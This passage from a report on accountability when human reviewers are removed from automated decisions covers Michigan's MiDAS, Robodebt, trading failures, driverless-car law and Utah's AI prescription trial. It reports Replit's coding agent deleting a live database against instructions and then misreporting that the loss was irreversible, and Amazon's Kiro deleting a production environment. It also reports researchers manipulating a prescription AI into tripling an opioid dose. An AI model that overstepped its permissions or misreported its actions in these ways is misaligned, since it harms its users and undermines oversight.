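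Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records that a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024. *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, from the claimants' law firm, Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers, says that more than 3,000 people share the money, an average of less than $6,700 each before any legal fees. Carr puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. Many of the others got refunds from the more than $20.8 million that the agency began returning in 2017, but they got nothing from this settlement for a lost home or a ruined credit record.

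Claims against individuals were less successful. The plaintiffs in *Cahoo* sued 19 agency employees and three contractors. By 2023 only two of the employees remained in the case, the agency's director and its head of policies and procedures. The appeals court held that both were immune. American officials are personally liable only if they violate a right that earlier cases have clearly established. The state had notified the four remaining plaintiffs months or years before it took anything from them, and no earlier case had clearly established that this procedure was unlawful.

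The director took the job six months after MiDAS launched. Someone else had led the project, and another manager's team had drafted many of the forms. Even without the immunity, it would have been hard to say who was to blame, because so many people were involved. Claims against two of the contractors were still pending at the time of the ruling.

### Robodebt and the missing compliance officers

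Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian programme that demanded repayment of welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services had long compared the income declared by people on benefits with the income their employers reported to the tax office. It used to investigate about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies a year. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details of each payment.

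From 2015 the department largely dropped those steps, according to the official inquiry's overview in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Recipients had to explain discrepancies themselves, usually online and sometimes for discrepancies dating back to 2010. If they didn't, the department spread the income their employer had reported evenly over the period and treated any apparent overpayment as a debt.

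Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in a year, all of it during 13 fortnights of full-time work. She claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, when she earned nothing. If the employer's report covered the whole year, the calculation was:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 per fortnight

The department would infer that she had failed to declare A$1,000 in every fortnight she had claimed for. She could face a debt and a 10% penalty even though she had reported her income correctly.

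Staff had occasionally used averaging before, often when the recipient agreed that their income had been steady. The department also knew that averaging was unreliable on its own. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from manual calculations, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Also in 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which bases benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight.

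The expected savings depended on doing without staff. The government planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. At the old rate, that would have taken:

866,857 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 43 years

Manual checks had therefore protected people in a way that probably nobody intended, by limiting how many of them the department could pursue.

The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Only about 40% of recipients made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could expect most people to receive averaged debts by default. As in Michigan, failing to respond counted against the person accused. Many recipients could not have proved their earnings anyway, because the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

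IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission as saying that removing the human element "was a key factor in the harm it did". That seems right, but staff did not help much when they applied the same rule. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version of the programme, in which employees handled the cases but still relied on the tax data when people did not respond.

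The harm was severe. The debts often ran to thousands of dollars, and many recipients were already in difficulty. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had died by suicide, and the commission was confident there had been other such deaths.

### Who answered for Robodebt

Robodebt lasted as long as it did partly because officials concealed its legal problem. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and said, falsely, that the method for calculating overpayments would not change. In April 2017, after officials had misled its investigation, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the programme was lawful. The Department of Social Services later paid a law firm for advice, which proved highly damaging to the programme, and left it in draft for more than a year. The government stopped relying on averaging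 alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that doing so was unlawful.

The Royal Commission named the people it held responsible. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had deliberately acted to mislead Cabinet. It also found that Michael Keenan, a minister who knew averaging could produce inaccurate debts, had failed to make sure his department was acting lawfully.

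The commission referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption agency. They included Scott Morrison, the former prime minister, who had approved the proposal's development in 2015 as social services minister. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by intentionally misleading officials at Social Services and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It found that the other four, including Morrison, had not acted corruptly. The agency did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence and criminal courts cannot use key admissions the two made during its investigation.

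These findings took two inquiries, the first of which alone heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents. The corruption findings are about what officials told other officials. They do not make anyone accountable for a particular person's debt, and in many cases no official had considered that person's circumstances.

In November 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million collected for the debts and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. Lawyers for the recipients appealed in 2024 to reopen that settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Attorney-General Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history.

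The Federal Court approved the robodebt settlement on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, lawyers expected to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. Someone who received an unlawful debt in 2016 could therefore wait 12 years for full compensation. Besides returning the money it took, the government will have paid A$587 million in interest and compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million in legal and administrative costs.

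The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people have a clear way to get a decision reviewed and a plain explanation of how the system works, and that departments open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider creating a body to audit automated decisions. It did not recommend that an official approve every automated decision.

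### AI agents on live systems

The documented failures of AI agents at work have been much smaller so far. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but it still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible, but Lemkin recovered the data.

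Lemkin had asked for an approval step, but the software did not enforce one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He promised Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones. He said the company was also working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

Nobody had approved the deletion, yet it was clear who was responsible. Lemkin noticed the problem quickly and was dealing with a single company, which accepted responsibility within days. It was also easy for the company to be generous, because the data was recovered and Lemkin had a large online audience.

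Responsibility was more disputed at Amazon. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that part of Amazon's cloud business had been interrupted for 13 hours the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Employees told the newspaper that the engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but had not needed it in this case.

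Amazon replied that the cause was user error in configuring access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one region. Even so, it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

The two accounts are compatible. Giving an engineer overly broad permissions is a human mistake, and a second reviewer might have stopped the agent from using them. But calling the incident "user error" draws attention to the engineer rather than to whoever decided that an agent could act with an engineer's permissions and no second approval.

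In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the *Financial Times* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed parts of this account and said only one of the incidents had involved AI tools. Sign-off would at least put an experienced person's name on each change, though senior engineers who have to approve many changes will tire like any other reviewer.

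The attack on Hugging Face is better documented than either of these incidents, but it is a poor example of removing a check. OpenAI was monitoring its test, but the monitoring failed.

### Comparing the cases

| | Michigan | Robodebt | Replit | Amazon, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check | Staff decision on each fraud finding | Officer's enquiries to recipient and employer | Enforced approval of changes | Second person's approval, according to employees |
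| What went wrong | Tens of thousands of wrong fraud findings | Unlawful debts based on averaged income | Deleted database | 13-hour interruption to one service |
| Who raised the alarm | Claimants, their lawyers and auditors | Government lawyers beforehand, then recipients and the press | The customer | Employees, through a newspaper |
| Who could explain it | Nobody could produce evidence for the findings | Officials, some of whom concealed the reason | Replit | Amazon, though employees stressed different causes |
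| Time to redress | About two years for many refunds, nearly nine for the settlement | Refunds from 2020, compensation into 2028 or later | Days | No compensation reported |
| Who paid | The state | The national government | Replit promised a refund | Amazon bore the repair costs |

An organisation was plainly answerable in each of these cases, so none left a clear liability gap. In the two public programmes, the organisation eventually paid. The victims' main difficulties were finding out how the decision had been made and then getting a court to act. Lemkin could see that his database was gone, but a Robodebt recipient saw only a letter about her own income and might have assumed that she had made a mistake years earlier. Only outside scrutiny showed that the same fault affected hundreds of thousands of people.

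The public programmes are weak evidence that removing reviewers itself caused the harm, because the agencies changed several other things at the same time. Both agencies treated a failure to respond as proof. Australia also adopted an unlawful rule and applied it to several past years at once, while Michigan had faulty data and an overloaded appeals system. A fairer test would have removed the compliance officers but kept their rules, for example by raising a debt only when the employer's payment records confirmed it. That version of Robodebt would probably have done far less harm, although it would have needed data that the department did not have.

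Human decisions were not reliable either. In the year to September 2016, after Michigan had put staff back in charge of fraud findings, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency decisions they reviewed. That figure is not comparable with MiDAS's 85%, because the decisions covered other disputes as well as fraud and people are more likely to appeal against bad decisions.

When removing a human check causes no harm, the removal is also much less likely to become known. If a clinic stops approving its agent's orders for gloves and nothing goes wrong, no court or newspaper will look into it. Companies rarely publish comparisons like Anthropic's between human approvals and an automated check. So these cases show how accountability can fail after a check is removed, but not how often it does.

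Even when removing human checks caused harm, complaints alone could understate it. In Michigan, appeals had resolved only 4,955 of the fraud findings from those two years, about 7% of the total. The agency found the other 43,928 errors only by rechecking findings that nobody had appealed.

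## Rules that assign responsibility without approval of each action

Michigan and Australia removed human checks first, then spent years arguing about who was responsible for the results. In a few other fields, lawmakers and regulators have decided much of this in advance. These fields include automated trading, where programs send orders too quickly for anyone to approve them, driverless taxis, and prescription renewals, which Utah is testing whether AI can handle without a doctor.

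### Trading programs and the Knight Capital loss

An American broker that sends orders directly to an exchange must follow the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the broker needs controls for erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders above pre-set credit and capital limits. The broker is responsible for these controls even if a customer's program generates the orders. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

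EU law is more specific about testing and stopping trading algorithms. A firm must test an algorithm before using it, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its launch and any substantial update, though not each trade. The firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately and to trace each order to an algorithm and to a trader, trading desk or client.

In 2012, limits that existed only on paper failed to stop a faulty trading system at Knight Capital, a large American broker. Knight was installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had not used since 2003, and on 1 August a new type of order switched it on. UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains that the system could not detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. City AM's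 *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reports that the system sent four million unintended orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, according to the SEC order that Courthouse News quotes. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working, which made those servers malfunction too.

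The SEC (2013) announced its first penalty under the market access rule, fining Knight Capital $12 million for inadequate safeguards and inadequate reviews of them. It also censured Knight and ordered it to hire an independent consultant, according to NYU Law. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. That loss was the greater punishment and pushed the company to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

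Most people who traded with Knight needed no compensation because their trades stood. The exchanges cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved the most. Knight was in much the same position as the clinic with its 5,000 boxes of gloves, and it needed $400 million from outside investors to survive.

A limit that people can click past is not much better than an unenforced one. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. For the rest, they produced 711 warnings in a list that the trader could dismiss without scrolling through it. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the order. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

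### Driverless vehicles in Britain and California

Arizona prosecuted Uber's safety driver for failing to supervise a car that was driving itself. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, the person in the driving seat will be immune from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself. That person must still be fit to drive, must take over if the car signals them to and gives them enough time, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts.

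Responsibility for the driving will pass to an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or the software's developer. To qualify, a company must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to meet its obligations. Its cars must drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. If a car breaks traffic rules, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or withdraw the authorisation. Where nobody in the car is expected to take over, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator will have further duties.

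An injured pedestrian would not have to work out which company was at fault. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays if the car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. The pedestrian does not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and so is in a much better position than the clinic's patient, who does.

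Most of this is not yet available. The 2018 law is in force, but it covers only vehicles that the government has officially recognised as self-driving, and there were none when Parliament passed the 2024 Act. In June 2025 the government said it would bring in the full system in the second half of 2027, with permits for small passenger services from spring 2026. People in private cars do not have the new immunity until the full system starts.

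California has had driverless taxis on its roads for years. A company needs a state permit to operate them, which specifies where and in what conditions its cars may drive, and must have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee. But until recently the police could not penalise a traffic offence by a car without a driver. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn and could not write a ticket because the car had no driver to receive it.

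Since 1 July 2026, the police have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. The notice carries no fixed fine, but the company has to report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can investigate and restrict or suspend the permit.

That power depends on what the company tells the regulator. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to federal regulators. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, partly because the state said the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise later admitted in a criminal case to filing a false report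 and paid a $500,000 fine. It reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million.

It was clear who was responsible for Cruise's taxi, but it was harder to prove what the taxi had done, because the company held the video and decided what to report.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Doctronic, an American health technology company, has an AI system that does the same job as the clinic's prescription agent. Utah's law allows the state to suspend particular rules for companies that want to test AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, but not to start new treatments, change doses or renew controlled drugs such as opioids. Federal law does not technically allow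 AI to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks a national prescription database for a newer version of the prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, recent illnesses and everything else she takes. If it finds conflicting information or a complicated case, it must refer her to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any time, and the pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system.

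The agreement reduces human review in three phases. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal afterwards, and from then on they check a sample of 5–10% each month. The trial was still in the first phase in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The article describes the second phase differently: the company will check only 10% of cases.

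Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. The doctors thought the system was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, and Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more.

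These figures are encouraging but limited. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though Utah has begun an independent review. Doctronic's doctors also judged the renewals on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a medicine and the AI failed to find it, a doctor reading the same information could easily agree with a dangerous renewal.

The first phase is also too small to detect rare errors. If nothing goes seriously wrong in *n* independent cases, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate at about 3 ÷ *n*. For one renewal each for 250 patients, that is:

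3 ÷ 250 = 1.2%

The clinic handles 2,000 renewals a month, so an error rate of 1.2% would mean 24 dangerous renewals every month. Adding the next 1,000 patients lowers the limit to 0.24%, or about five a month. Neither phase could reliably detect an error that injures one patient in 24,000 renewals, the rate in the earlier negligence example. The phases are good for finding common faults, but the clinic has to rely on the monthly samples to find the rest.

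Within weeks of the trial's launch, researchers manipulated Doctronic's system into tripling a patient's opioid dose, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. In the status report *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, published about three months into the trial, Utah's AI office acknowledges that the system is vulnerable to deliberate misuse, but says that hard limits prevent it from dispensing controlled drugs without authorisation and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

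Doctors' organisations object mainly to the later phases. The American College of Physicians argues that a renewal request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and opposes letting AI approve renewals unless a doctor reviews them and is accountable at the time. Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only after it was made. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason to continue the first phase, but it does not address the board's concern about the later ones.

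Utah is nevertheless expanding its programme. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists trials by Doctronic and three other companies, and says the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. One of the companies, Legion Health, renews psychiatric prescriptions. PYMNTS reports that Legion must score above 99% in its second phase before the state allows lighter review. Doctronic's 91%, or even 97%, would fall below that threshold if the state measured it the same way.

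### The clinic's patient under Utah's rules

In Utah's first phase, a doctor would have reviewed the clinic's unsafe renewal before the pharmacy received it. In the third phase, a doctor would probably never see it. Even if the monthly sample included it, the review would come too late if the patient had already taken the medicine. Her safety would depend on the system's questions about her other medicines.

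Those questions might catch a medicine missing from her file, but she might also forget to mention one that the file lists. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the trial should require access to patients' existing health records. Improvements to the trial listed in slides from the State of Utah include better use of such records, new terms to clarify liability, and the removal of one drug.

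If the patient fell ill, she would know whom to sue, because the agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system. The agreement preserves all of an injured person's existing legal remedies but adds none. She would still have to prove that Doctronic was careless or, if the court treats the software as a product, that the software was defective.

It is also uncertain whether there would be enough money to pay malpractice claims. Doctronic must have the financial resources to run the system responsibly, but the agreement does not set a minimum amount of insurance. The company says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. In the same piece, Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says the courts have not worked out who is liable, mostly because nobody has brought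 the question to them.

One clause acknowledges that a clinician's oversight may be only nominal. A prescription normally carries a clinician's name, even if the AI system did all the work. Utah promises not to take licensing action against a clinician whose only role is to be the "named prescriber" and who has no contact with the patient. This protects clinicians from becoming moral crumple zones, at least before the licensing authorities, though a patient could still try to sue them.

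### What the three fields have in common

| Element | Automated trading | Driverless vehicles | Utah's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named party | Broker or trading firm | Authorised company in Britain, permit holder in California | Doctronic |
| Limits on actions | Credit, capital and order limits | Approved roads and conditions | Listed drugs, renewals only |
| Ability to stop | Firm can cancel all outstanding orders (EU) | Regulator can suspend the permit or authorisation | System refers cases to doctors, and the state can end the trial at any time |
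| Records | Each order traceable to an algorithm and a trader, desk or client (EU) | Crash reports and data from the car | Log of every decision, monthly reports to the state |
| Money to pay | The firm's own capital | Compulsory insurance or an equivalent guarantee | Company's malpractice policy, with no minimum in the agreement |

All three also require permission in advance. Brokers need a licence, driverless taxis need a permit, and Doctronic needs its agreement with the state. Regulators can threaten to withdraw that permission even if no victim sues. They also know which companies to watch, whereas no regulator has a list of businesses that let an AI agent pay their invoices.

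Each element has to work in practice, as the failures at Knight and Cruise show. Knight had a position limit that did not stop anything, and Cruise had records but left out the worst part. Everyone knew which company was responsible in both cases, but that did not prevent the harm.

### Graduated autonomy for general-purpose agents

Singapore hosted an effort to write similar principles for AI agents in general. The effort produced the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, with a companion report on managing agents' risks. The report recommends limiting an agent's permissions to those its current task needs and giving it an identity that shows whom it acts for, logs that people can check for tampering, and a stop mechanism it cannot disable.

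It also accepts that nobody can approve every action in a long task. It recommends graduated autonomy, "earned rather than granted by default". Developers would relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, much as Utah plans to do. IMDA's framework likewise keeps approvals for the riskiest actions and any others the user specifies.

This would work well for the clinic's glove orders. A manager could approve every order for three months and then only orders above 1,000 boxes. The limit has an obvious unit, the likely mistakes are easy to list, and those mistakes would mainly harm the clinic itself.

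Limits are harder to set in advance for an agent told to "deal with my correspondence". Correspondence has no equivalent of a maximum number of boxes, and one short email can reveal a patient's diagnosis or defame a competitor. The clinic can still limit the agent's tools without defining the task in advance, for example by letting it send messages to existing contacts but only draft messages to strangers. Such limits will sometimes block useful work, and they won't stop a harmful message to an existing contact.

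A good record in one setting may also not justify giving an agent autonomy in another. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its offices. The first attempt lost money, but a later one with better models and tools went much better. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

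The agent itself also changes. EU trading rules require someone to authorise any substantial update to an algorithm, but an AI agent's developer may replace its model without telling the clinic. Bengio and colleagues warn that the risks of agents that improve themselves will be hard to assess because the agents keep changing. An agent's record should count only for the version, tools and kind of task that produced it. The clinic would then have to bring back some approvals after each major update, and it would be tempted to skip this step.

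Naming one responsible party is also harder for a general-purpose agent. Utah could name Doctronic because Doctronic both builds and runs its system. Several companies are usually involved in a general-purpose agent, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that "no single actor controls the full stack". They therefore divide the work of managing risks among developers, deployers and cloud platforms. That division makes sense for prevention, but a victim seeking compensation needs one defendant who can pay.

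A legislature could follow Britain's rule for self-driving cars and make deployers of AI agents pay victims first, with compulsory insurance behind them. However, insurers know roughly what harm a car can do and can look up its owner by its number plate, whereas an agent might expose medical records, break into a company or write an insulting blog post about a volunteer programmer, and nobody may know who runs it. Bengio and colleagues say methods for pricing agents' failures are "still nascent", and some American insurers would rather exclude AI altogether.

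An official register would help people identify agents. According to Bengio and colleagues, guidance from China's internet regulator calls for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, capabilities and certification. A register works best for agents from established companies, because careless or criminal operators could skip registration.

These rules therefore apply better to particular permissions than to whole agents. A legislature could require limits, logs and insurance from anyone who lets an agent make payments, prescribe medicines or control vehicles, regardless of what else the agent does. Ordinary liability law would still govern harm outside these categories, such as harm from the blog post about Shambaugh.

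### Executives as nominal overseers

If nobody approves each action, the law can instead make a senior person answerable for the system. But that person may know no more about what the agent is doing than a reviewer who has 5.4 seconds to check each action. An executive who signs an annual certificate drafted by the legal department provides only nominal oversight.

Knight's chief executive had signed such a certificate. The SEC found it defective because it stated only that Knight had processes to comply with the market access rule, not that its controls complied. The annual certification did not reveal that the $2 million limit was not connected to anything.

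Still, an executive can delay a launch, hire more testers or switch the system off, whereas the clinic's reviewer can only refuse the action on her screen. Blaming the executive is fair if she has those powers and the information to use them. Liability would be misplaced if she had no say over the budget or if the engineers hid a failed test from her.

A British banking case shows how regulators can judge an executive's responsibility for a failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that failed on a large scale and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the main supplier, not just for holding the post. Among other failings, he had relied on the supplier's assurance that it was ready without questioning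 it enough. The bank was also held responsible, and paid a £48.65 million fine and £32.7 million to customers.

The Automated Vehicles Act will similarly require a company to nominate an individual to be responsible for the safety information it gives the regulator. If the company gives false information or withholds it, that individual can be prosecuted too, but has a defence if they took all reasonable precautions. This gives the nominee a strong reason to ask engineers difficult questions and record the answers. A company could still choose someone too junior to get honest answers from engineers, so a regulator should check whether the nominee has ever delayed a launch or stopped a system.
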